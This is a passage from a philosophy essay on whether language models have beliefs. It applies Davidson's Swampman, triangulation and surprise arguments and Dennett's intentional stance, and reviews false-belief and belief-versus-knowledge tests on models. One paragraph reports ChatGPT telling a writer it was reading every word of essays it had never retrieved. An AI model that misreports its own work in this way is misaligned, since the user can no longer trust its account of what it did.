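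Davidson had already taken this idea to an extreme in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks home, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. According to Davidson, Swampman can't recognise these friends, because he has never met them, and he has no thoughts, because his words and apparent memories lack the right causal history.

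In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson uses a similar case to work out what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker. We could take away the person's origin, and we could replace the material with silicon or even reconstituted orange juice if it worked the same way. Size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communication. But a thinker must have a history of learning from the world. Swampman is not yet a thinker because he lacks that history, and it doesn't matter that lightning made him. Presumably he would begin to have thoughts as he got to know the people and dogs around him, though Davidson admits it is unclear exactly what kind of history is needed.

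Many philosophers don't accept this verdict. Jerry Fodor thought that Swampman would mean water by "water", even though water had never caused him to say it, because water would cause him to say it in situations close to the actual one. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* agrees with Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig that the Swampman example is in tension with Davidson's own theory of radical interpretation, and argues that the tension goes deeper than they thought, because Davidson relies on two incompatible accounts of meaning. Swampman has every disposition that made Davidson interpretable, so if having beliefs is a matter of being correctly interpretable, it is hard to see what he lacks.

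Davidson can reply that a suitable interpreter must know about a creature's past as well as its dispositions. This makes his view consistent, but he then needs a reason to care about the past. Leclerc, in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, mentions that Davidson uses causal history to explain how people can learn a language at all. The cogs provide another reason, though a limited one, since they show that a different history can change what a word is about but not that a speaker with no history means nothing.

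### Chess, timetables and programs

Davidson also asks what we would have to add to the computers of 1990 before we could say that they had thoughts. To play chess, he argues, one has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this takes some idea of rules, of games and of doing things for their own sake. A desire to win also competes with other desires and fades after repeated frustration. Chess computers had nothing like this, so he thought they played chess only in a metaphorical sense. Similarly, a computer could tell a traveller when the Tuesday morning Alitalia flight from Turin to London departed, but it did not know this, because it did not know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Both examples apply his holism. He thought that designers could in principle supply what was missing, and he found no certain reason why an artefact could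 not think, hope and act like a person.

Davidson argues that the designer of such an artefact could not find out what it thinks by consulting its program. A program specifies which marks lead to which other marks, but not that "Turin" stands for a city. The designer may intend some element to represent Turin, but that does not settle whether it represents Turin for the machine. Davidson compares this to the situation of a person who counts sheep to fall asleep, with an occasional goat slipping in, and forgets the words "sheep" and "goat". The counter can still identify every animal by its number, and can even list the numbers of the goats so far, but cannot state the generalisation that goats have horns. Likewise, someone who knew only the program could identify every state of the machine but could not sort the states by what they are about. Understanding a program also does not involve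 the standards of good reasoning on which an interpreter has to rely.

Someone with a complete list of a language model's weights would be in much the same position as Davidson's designer. Anthropic's researchers had more than the weights when they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, but they could label the patterns that way only because they already read the model's words as English.

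### Which conditions language models meet

A model that has only ever received text produces its own answers, with no hidden typist. The complaint about the timetable has little force against such a model, since a model that can describe the flight can also describe Turin, airports and the days of the week. This leaves open whether its answers are coherent enough for an interpreter. It is less clear that the model has the wants that playing chess requires. Training fitted the model's weights to text that a vast number of people had written, and no programmer wrote rules for connecting its words. But this only replaces Davidson's programmer with many writers. The model's answers about dogs depend on what those writers knew about dogs, and the answers alone cannot show that the model has any knowledge of its own.

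A text-only model fails the condition that an interpreter can observe it responding to a shared world. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a similar point by comparing Bob, who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple chatbot that gives the same answer. Human speakers can settle a disagreement by consulting the world, and so can "triangulate" on it, but the chatbot cannot. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds an everyday example: we can ask a person to check whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot cannot go and look. Shanahan's claim is weaker than Davidson's, since it is about when the word "belief" is appropriate without caveats. Shanahan thinks that the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain sight, tools and bodies.

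Whether a text-only model has a suitable history depends on which of Davidson's formulations we use. In "Representation and Interpretation" he says that a thought about squid must somehow trace back causally to squid. A text-only model might meet this condition, because squid affected the people who wrote about them. In "Turing's Test" he says that a computer which has never experienced a dog can't mean dog. This stricter condition, which the model fails, can't be right for every concept, since people think about plenty of things they know only from books. Davidson's considered view seems to be that causal contact is necessary in the most basic cases and that other thoughts depend on those. A text-only model has no basic cases, because it depends on other people's contact with the world for everything.

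Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, concede that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from animals, but they don't think it rules out reference. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information. They argue that some chatbots meet both conditions because developers train them further to give accurate answers. This training preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. If they are right, even a text-only model can have a history that gives its states content. This would not make it a thinker because, as they say explicitly, a system can have such states without having a mind.

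Current models can also take in images, use tools and work for hours on a single task. The table applies Davidson's conditions to both kinds of model.

| Condition | Text-only model | 2026 model with images, tools and long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| It produces its own answers | Met | Met |
| It has a large stock of related information and desires | Information: met. Desires: unclear | Information: met. Desires: unclear, though it pursues goals over many steps |
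| An interpreter can see what its words respond to | Fails | Met with a live camera or a robot, partly met with photographs and web pages |
| It and the interpreter respond to an object and to each other's responses | Fails, unless text counts as the object | Met in some uses |
| It has learned from contact with the things its words are about | Fails on the strict wording, unclear on the loose one | Unclear |

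How an image reaches a model affects what we can take the model's words to be about. If a user uploads a photograph and the model answers that it shows a dog, the nearest thing they are both responding to is the photograph. By Davidson's reasoning about the lion, it is then unclear whether the model's word is about dogs or pictures. If the user instead points a phone camera at a dog in the park, light from the dog reaches the camera and the user's eyes by different routes, so the nearest common cause is the dog itself. The user can then cover the dog with a blanket or bring along a cat, and see whether the answers change. Presenting dogs without kennels and kennels without dogs would also test Shanahan's 2022 worry that a model might produce "dog" because there is a kennel in the picture.

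*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says that, as of early 2026, neither looking up documents nor training on images had closed the gap between words and things. It cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compares training on images to replacing a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese with one that explains them with pictures that are themselves only statistical encodings. This is a reasonable objection to training on stored pictures and captions, but it is less convincing against a live camera, at least for Davidson. Human brains encode light too, and what matters to him is the object that causes the response and the other person responding to the same object.

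Tools give a model access to a narrow part of the world that it shares with the user. When the agent in the museum example finds no tickets for Monday and buys two for Tuesday, the user can visit the same website and check the booking. The agent still encounters mostly text, but its words now have consequences that both it and the user can observe.

A body helps only if the model learns from it. Shanahan discusses SayCan, a robot system in which a language model scores possible actions for usefulness (such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill) and a separate module uses sensors to judge which actions are feasible. The language model had learned only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that attaching a language model to a robot in this way adds nothing to what its words refer to, and they hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. But they consider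 newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting because their training links what they perceive to what they do and whether it succeeds. Of existing systems, these probably come closest to what Davidson wanted.

Long tasks matter because of what Davidson says about history. We know roughly how people learned their words, but an interpreter has to watch an artefact long enough to see some of its history. If an agent discovers in its first hour that a file is missing, and is still planning around the problem two hours later, it has learned something from the world while an interpreter could watch. But what it learned lasts only as long as the text that records it, and nobody watched it learn the word "file". Davidson's condition is too vague to settle whether this is enough. Turing had suggested giving a machine the mind of a child and letting it learn, but only as a way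 to save effort in building a thinking machine. Davidson apparently thought some such learning was the only way to build one, but he never specified how much.

### Kuczynski's charge of fallacy

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that a being with no causal connection to Socrates cannot think about Socrates, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that such a being cannot think at all. A brain in a vat could dream, and someone who dreams of a pink elephant is thinking even though there is no elephant. The brain could grasp general propositions, such as "some four-legged creature is moving about", because having the concept of a leg only requires knowing what legs do. It would also be as good at mathematics as a twin with a body.

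Davidson moves from the claim that the computer can't mean dog to the claim that there is no reason to think it means anything, but the second claim needs its own argument. Mathematics is the hardest case for him. Nobody has causal contact with numbers, so it is not obvious why a text-only model that proves a theorem should be less able than a mathematician to mean something by its mathematical terms.

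Kuczynski's other examples are less persuasive. Knowing what legs do involves concepts such as walking and support, and Davidson would ask what makes any of the brain's states about walking or support. The dreaming brain has experiences, which a language model may lack, so our confidence that dreamers think doesn't carry over to the model.

Kuczynski argues that even if a being without causal connections grasps no propositions at all, it could still be intelligent. Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid, so we should then stop defining intelligence as skill with propositions. That may be right, but belief is an attitude to a proposition, so a machine that grasps no propositions could be highly intelligent and have no beliefs.

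### Meaning inherited from other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has read one sentence about Peano and texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact Gödel proved it. Luke has nevertheless said something false about Peano, and not something true about Gödel, although his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out the same sentence would have said nothing. The difference is that Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke developed this view of reference, known as externalism. If it is correct, a model's lack of contact with Peano doesn't stop its word "Peano" from referring to him. (Names that models coin for themselves raise a separate problem.)

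Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership too easy, since Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same stuff as others do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that the appeal to history can make reference seem to involve too little, as if it were just a link from the output back through the training data to an object.

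Even if models do belong to a speech community, this does little to weaken Davidson's case. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss whether a model's words refer and set aside whether the model itself does, and Davidson already agrees that the words have meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate the two questions more sharply, arguing that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary English meanings whether or not the chatbot has a mind. In one of their examples, from 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it assured her that it was reading "every word" of pieces it had not retrieved. To call this false, we have to give the words their ordinary meaning, but we don't have to decide whether ChatGPT believed them.

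One of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples should trouble Davidson. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to other people only by a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages. They suggest that most people would say he has joined the speech community and can refer to Peano. If so, a speaker may not need to share any objects with others apart from text. Davidson could reply that we are influenced by knowing that Izzy is human. When Izzy sends the message "Get me out of here!", we assume that he wants to get out, but we are not entitled to assume the same of a text-only model. I think this reply weakens the example but does not fully answer it.

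Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, traces meaning to the designers instead. The philosopher Steffen Koch holds that models borrow reference from the posts in their training data, much as Luke borrows it from what he read. Wheeler objects that training uses the posts only as data about word sequences, as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. According to Wheeler, the outputs are true or false because designers built the system to produce true sentences. A thermostat displays a truth about the temperature in the same way, and a bank's automated message to "Samuel" refers to the right customer although no employee has him in mind. A "swamp-LLM", an identical model that came about by accident, would state no truths because nobody designed it to.

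This is close to Davidson's case of the programmer who supplies the meaning, and it gives us no more reason to attribute beliefs to the model than to the thermostat. Wheeler also suggests that a model achieves a "virtual shared world" that partly fills the role of triangulation. The support for this is thin, because Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, and an interpreter cannot watch a model respond to things in a virtual world that only the model has.

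### The argument that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Davidson and deny that even the words a model produces have meaning. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a particular occasion, and that models have no such intentions. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal and the object is a baseball bat, she has said something false, however her listeners take it. The intention can be implicit, and may be just the way her concepts guide her speech. On their view, we read a model's output as though a competent speaker had produced it, which gives it an "ersatz meaning" from which we can still learn a great deal.

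Their case that models lack even implicit intentions rests partly on the claim that a model gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only when the word enters the network. Once attention has brought in the context, the vector for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

They have a better argument, which uses an imaginary language, English*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If a community wrote in English* and the statistics of its text were identical to ours, training would produce the same weights and the same outputs. So a text-only model is not sensitive to what its words mean. An externalist can answer that the two models' words would still refer to different things because their histories would differ. The example therefore doesn't prove that the outputs are meaningless,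 but it supports Davidson's claim that an interpreter who has only the text cannot tell what a model means by it. Adding a camera would make the two cases distinguishable, because speakers of English* would use "dog" when something other than a dog was in view, and a model that learned from their words and images together would do the same.

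## Must a believer understand what a belief is?

A camera would help an interpreter find out what a model's words are about, but Davidson also requires a believer to grasp that it can be wrong. On his view, only a creature with the concept of belief can grasp this, and only a creature that interprets what others say can have that concept. He argued for this in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and more fully in "Rational Animals" (1982), and used it to deny that dogs and other animals without language have beliefs. Language models pose the opposite problem, because they produce fluent language but it is unclear whether they can think.

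### Why Davidson denied beliefs to dogs

In "Rational Animals", Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought anyone watching would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks exactly which belief this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe the cat went up the oak without believing it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to see what would make only one of these descriptions right for a dog. The dog would also need general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and can burn.

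Davidson concedes that this suggests only that there can't be much thought without language. His case that there can't be any goes roughly as follows:

1. Every propositional attitude requires beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs can be surprised.
3. To be surprised is, among other things, to come to believe that an earlier belief of one's own was false. This requires the concept of a belief.
4. A belief is a state that can be true or false, so anyone with the concept of a belief has the idea of objective truth, meaning how things are whatever anyone believes.
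5. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the idea of objective truth.
6. Therefore only creatures with language have propositional attitudes.

Suppose someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, then empties it and finds none. They stop believing the coin is there. A creature could go through this change, and even be startled, without being surprised in Davidson's sense. Surprise also requires noticing the contrast between what one believed before and believes now. Davidson claims that a creature incapable of such surprise has no beliefs at all, though he doesn't hold that all thinking is self-conscious or that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

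The philosopher Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that reflects without language. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches alone on Earth, where people watch him through one-way mirrors. He heats a piece of metal, tries to hammer it out, and fails twice. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and also thoughts about them. But he objects that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements assumes what it is supposed to show. His complaint about the wording is fair, but he doesn't offer a better account of what Arthur was doing for those fifteen minutes.

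Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as a sceptic about animals who holds only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. This position is easier to accept than a denial that such creatures think, but it doesn't fit everything Davidson wrote. In "The Emergence of Thought", he says that dogs do not have beliefs. The sceptical position is also close to the denial for an interpretivist. If having a belief is a matter of being correctly interpretable, a belief that no interpreter could ever be right to ascribe is hard to distinguish from no belief.

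### Triangulation and the idea of objective truth

Davidson admits he doesn't know how to prove premise 5. He has no idea how else a creature could arrive at the idea of objective truth, and he offers an analogy in place of an argument. Someone bolted to the ground could tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. Someone who can move could sight the tree from two places and calculate its distance from the two angles and the length of the line between the places. In Davidson's analogy, two speakers responding to the same object correspond to the two places, and language corresponds to the line between them.

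Davidson uses triangulation to explain what words are about, but he also uses it to explain how people can have the concept of truth. An observer can identify what the two people hiding from the lion are reacting to even if neither has that concept. According to Davidson, they can have it only if each takes the other to be thinking about the same lion. Then it makes sense for one to think that the other is wrong about the lion, and for both to think of it as being a certain way regardless of what either believes.

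Ludwig (2011) explains in *Triangulation Triangulated* why interpreting other people would give someone a use for the idea of error. The two halves of charity, correspondence and coherence, sometimes conflict because people see things from different positions. The interpreter of "Bova", for example, had to conclude that the farmer was wrong about the bull behind the hedge to make sense of him. Nobody could interpret this way without distinguishing what a speaker believes from what is true.

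This shows that interpreters need the idea of objective truth, but Davidson also has to show that nobody else can have it. Ludwig gives a convincing counterexample. A walker sees what looks like a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, the walker sees only a small withered tree. The walker also believes that men do not turn into trees, and the obvious way to reconcile these beliefs is to conclude that the earlier one was false. The second perspective comes from the same person at a later time and requires no speech.

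Davidson could reply that the walker might go from one belief to another without noticing any contrast between them. Ludwig accepts that the change of belief doesn't require the concept of belief. But a walker who had the concept would have a use for it here, which is enough to refute the claim that only communication gives the concept a use. Someone who goes closer to get a better look also seems to treat one view of the hillside as more reliable than another.

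Ludwig adds that one thinker might recognise another without sharing a language with it, as Malcolm's observers seem to do with the dog. Davidson can't reply that the dog isn't a thinker because it has no language, since that is what he is trying to prove.

Ludwig also questions whether a believer must have actually communicated with anyone. When we check what concepts people have, we look at what they can do with them, not at how they acquired them. If this is right, the argument shows at most that a believer must be able to use language. That requirement would be much easier for a language model to meet, because it wouldn't matter that the model learned to use "believe" mainly from text written by strangers. Ludwig's point also conflicts with Davidson's view that Swampman, who can do everything Davidson could do but lacks his history, has no thoughts.

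### Roskies's dilemma

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, asks how much a creature must be able to do to count as having the concept of belief. On a demanding reading, it must be able to pass a false-belief test. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a bowl. A child who understands that Anna has a false belief will say that she will look in the drawer. On the standard view, children begin to pass at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. So creatures can have beliefs without having the concept of belief in this sense. Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs much earlier, based on how long infants look at different outcomes. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language, and Davidson's argument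 fails in that case too.

On an undemanding reading of this requirement, a creature only has to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies argues that infants and animals without language can do this. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with another toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies thinks they must have registered a mismatch between what they expected and what they saw, and trusted their eyes.

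An intermediate reading requires a believer to be able to ascribe beliefs to others, but not necessarily to pass the full test. Roskies allows that ascribing beliefs might require language, but finds no good reason to think that every believer must be able to do it. Roskies concludes that the argument either has a false premise or changes the meaning of "concept of belief" partway through.

The objection based on Wynn's infants is weaker than it looks, because registering a mismatch is something very simple systems can do. Pretraining a language model consists largely of measuring mismatches. For each token in the training text, the software computes a quantity that information theorists call surprisal:

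$$s = -\log_2 P(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Training lowers a model's average surprisal. If the model gives "Mondays" a probability of 0.9 and the next word is "Mondays", the surprisal is about 0.15 bits. If the next word is "Sundays", which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the surprisal is about 3.6 bits. Early predictive-text programs compared predictions with actual words similarly, and nobody thinks they had the concept of belief. Roskies could answer that infants do more than produce an error signal, because they represent the toys behind the screen. But premise 3 requires them to represent their own beliefs about the toys, and representing the toys is not enough for that. Davidson can reasonably say that Wynn's infants may have been startled without being surprised.

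Toddlers are a harder case for Davidson. A two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" seems to have beliefs if anyone does. His best reply is that she already has some idea that the ball might not be there, even though she can't yet predict what a mistaken person will do. To pass a false-belief test, a child also has to follow a story and avoid blurting out where an object really is, so she could have the concept of belief and still fail. This reply is plausible, but it implies that a language model that fails the test may also have the concept.

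### Why fluent text doesn't settle the matter

Davidson's doubts about Malcolm's dog mostly don't carry over to language models. A model can distinguish the claim that the cat went up the oak from the claim that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and it can explain that trees have roots and burn. Davidson also says linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature has the idea of objective truth. This might suggest that anything that chats as well as a current model has this idea.

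This conclusion would be premature because, for Davidson, communication requires each party to have the concept of a shared world and to think correctly that the other has it too. We would therefore have to know that a model has the idea of objective truth before we could know that it communicates in this sense, so we can't infer the idea from the communication. Davidson thinks a dog can't have beliefs because it lacks language, but he can't treat a model's fluent text as proof that it has them.

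Davidson also wouldn't treat the fact that people correct models during training as evidence that the models understand what a belief is. When human raters mark an answer as bad, training makes similar answers less likely, but this could happen without the model grasping that the answer was false. In a passage that Couto quotes, Davidson compares toilet training a child or a dog to "fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow". Neither the bathtub nor the learner acquires a concept. Couto applies this to vervet monkeys. Adult vervets seem to correct young ones that give the wrong alarm call, and the young ones improve, but this doesn't show that they understand that their earlier calls were mistakes. For Davidson, what matters is how a trained model can use the distinction between belief and truth.

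### False-belief tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models can keep track of what someone in a story believes when that belief is false. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, one of the best-known early studies, Kosinski (2024) gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. Each task included a story in which someone has a false belief, three similar stories in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. With Anna's keys, for example, Anna might watch Ben move them in one true-belief story, and a reversed version would start with the keys in the bowl. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve a task. Someone who guessed between two places each time would solve a task about once in 256 attempts.

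The oldest models solved none of the tasks. A GPT-3 model from November 2022 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT each solved 20%, and ChatGPT-4 from June 2023 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds solve. The matched stories make it unlikely that ChatGPT-4 was just choosing the place where the object had started. But all 40 tasks use a format that psychologists have written about for decades, so a model could have learned a lot about such stories without being able to track beliefs in other situations.

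*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gives reason for caution about what such tests measure. The researchers tested 41 models with public weights and found that 34% were sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Larger models were more sensitive, but none fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on human readers. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the prompt used "John thinks..." than when it used "John looks in the...". The word "thinks" apparently hints that John may be wrong, and a model can learn this from the statistics of ordinary text. A model could therefore get some answers right because of the wording, without working out what John has seen. However, people respond to the same hint, and a model that has learned that "thinks" leaves room for error has learned part of what the word means.

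The strongest models now do much better on a harder test. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, gives results for a test that asks about the same situation in several ways. For example, some questions ask what a particular person believes, and others ask for a list of people. The strictest score gives credit only when a model gets all of the related questions right. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3. In 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5. Developers have released newer models since.

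The strict score matters more for Davidson than the accuracy on any one kind of question, because he thinks that having a concept means being able to use it across many connected judgments. People did almost equally well on every version of the question, whereas models often got one version right and another wrong, even though both required the same reasoning. If a model correctly says that Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer, but then lists her among the people who know where they are, an interpreter has reason to doubt that it means what we mean by "thinks". The 2026 models make such mistakes much less often than GPT-4 did, and people make them too. Davidson never says how consistent a thinker must be, so a score of 67 against 87 doesn't clearly show whether the models are consistent enough.

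### Belief, knowledge and fact

Another test checks whether models distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. Some of the questions look trivial. For example, a user might write, "I believe goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Do I believe this?" The right answer is yes, even though the belief is false.

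All the models had trouble with questions of this kind. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. These models seem to deny that people believe something on the grounds that it isn't true. If they did this everywhere, it would be good evidence that they lacked the idea of a false belief, and so lacked the contrast Davidson considers essential.

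The models don't make this error everywhere. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that models did much better when the belief belonged to a third person. Their average accuracy was 80.7% on these questions and 54.4% when the user stated a false belief, though both require the same concept. R1's score of 14.4% is also too low to be the result of guessing, which suggests that R1 was instead answering whether the claim about goldfish is true. This may be a side effect of training models to correct users' misconceptions. A charitable interpreter looks for this sort of explanation when errors cluster in one place, and this one is fairly good. The failure is still a practical problem. Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) points out that people are using these systems in medicine and law, where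 a doctor or lawyer may need to know about someone's false belief.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that models had a weak grasp of the fact that knowledge requires truth. If Mary knows that the museum is closed, it is closed, but if she only believes it, it may be open. This failure is harder to explain as helpful correction. Davidson's argument doesn't use the concept of knowledge, but a model that mixes up "knows" and "believes" doesn't firmly understand how belief relates to truth.

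### How a model handles its own mistakes

These tests measure how well a model judges other people's beliefs, while Davidson's argument is about recognising one's own errors. The false-belief tests also use made-up stories, so the model never has to compare a belief with anything that it and the interpreter can both observe. Passing them is good evidence that a model can use the word "believes" properly. To find out whether the model can be surprised, an interpreter would have to see what it does when something it said turns out to be false.

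Suppose an agent tells a user that the museum is open on Mondays, books a Monday lunch nearby, and then finds that the museum sells no Monday tickets. It might simply offer Tuesday tickets, which would be like Davidson's octopus choosing a different letter. But it might also tell the user that its earlier answer was wrong, cancel the lunch because it depended on that answer, and leave the train tickets alone because they are valid all week. In the second case, the agent treats its earlier answer as a mistake about how things are and works out what else the mistake affects.

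The words "I was wrong" would not be enough, since a model may have learned to apologise whenever a user objects. The interpreter can check for this by objecting to correct answers as well as incorrect ones. If the model gives up both equally readily, we can't tell from its apologies whether it can distinguish what it believed from what is true. If it defends the correct answers with evidence, gives up the incorrect ones and repairs the plans that depended on them, it is doing what the farmer did when he took back his remark about the bull. Whether its apologies accurately report its internal states is a separate question. Davidson could still object that the model lacks the right history, but he would have little reason to deny that it understands what a mistake is.

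## The case that predictable behaviour is enough

People who book museum tickets through an AI agent will say it thinks the museum is closed on Mondays before they have seen how it handles mistakes, because saying so helps them predict what it will do. Daniel Dennett turned this practice into a theory of belief. On his version of interpretivism, a system really has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and no other practicable method works as well.

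### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three methods of prediction, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use a thing's physical state and the laws of physics to predict what it will do. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers or natural selection shaped it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent.

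In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) explains how the intentional stance works. We ask what the system ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. A dehydrated animal that can see a pool should want to drink and believe that the pool contains water, so we expect it to go there, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting. We can't predict its speed or path this way.

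According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Nothing inside it has to state the belief. Someone playing against a chess computer has to consider whether the computer wants to capture a bishop, even if its program contains no line about wanting anything. But Dennett still thinks that whether something has a belief is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real, because they wouldn't see that the stockbroker could have placed the same order by many different movements.

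Dennett adds that we should take the intentional stance only when it lets us predict things we couldn't feasibly predict otherwise, and that we shouldn't ascribe beliefs more specific than those predictions require. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from a fish tank, so it can't believe that the room is too hot. At most, in Frankish's paraphrase, it believes that "the something is too something".

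### What Dennett drops from Davidson

Dennett keeps Davidson's requirement that a believer's behaviour form a rational pattern. He also keeps much of the requirement that its beliefs be largely true, because the interpreter starts from what the system ought to believe. But Dennett doesn't require the system to use words or to grasp that it can be wrong. If it does use words, the interpreter doesn't have to trace them to objects that both of them can observe.

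Malcolm's dog therefore counts as a believer, since we can predict that it will bark up at the oak by assuming it has a belief about where the cat went. When Davidson asks whether this belief is about the oak or the oldest tree in sight, Dennett can reply that we should say only that the dog thinks the cat is up there. This seems better than denying that the dog has any belief because we can't specify its content precisely.

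On Dennett's view, Swampman has beliefs too, because his friends can predict him as well as they could predict Davidson. An interpreter may use a system's history to work out what it ought to believe, but for Dennett the ascription is right because it predicts successfully. This removes the condition of Davidson's that is hardest for a language model to meet, so a text-only model could believe that dogs bark even if it had never responded to a dog in anyone's company.

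Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) applies a view of this kind to chatbots. In their formulation, a system has whatever beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough when combined with the assumption that it is rational. The standard way to make that assumption precise is to say that the system chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$EV(a) = \sum_w P(w)\,V(a, w)$$

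Here $P(w)$ is the system's credence that the world is in state $w$, and $V(a, w)$ is how much it wants the result of doing $a$ in that state. The interpreter looks for credences and values that predict what the system does across many situations.

In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein explains that he and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. They don't ascribe these attitudes to the trained network as a whole. On this view, if a model tells one user that the museum is closed on Mondays and another that it is open, no single agent has contradicted itself.

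The assumption of rationality is essential. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we could make sense of any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and desires to the system. For example, we could explain why a stone lies still by saying that it wants to do so above all else. So on this view, predictability is enough only if the predictions come from beliefs and desires that a rational agent would have in the circumstances.

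### A model coins a name

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that language models meet this standard, starting from how the models use names. The opposing view, which they call "bibliotechnism", is their version of the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a "cultural technology" like the library or the printing press. According to bibliotechnism, models pass on information that people have already produced, but they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

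When someone photocopies a biography of Shakespeare, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare because it comes from a page whose author was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference, and argue that new sentences can also have derivative meaning. Suppose a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data to produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because it inherits its words and structure from meaningful text. If language models do something similar on a much larger scale, a bibliotechnist can accept that their new sentences have meaning.

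But this explanation requires each name to have a source in the data. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald give an example in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4, was asked to pick a historical person, give them an unrelated made-up name, and state true facts so that the user could guess who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a purer case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist.

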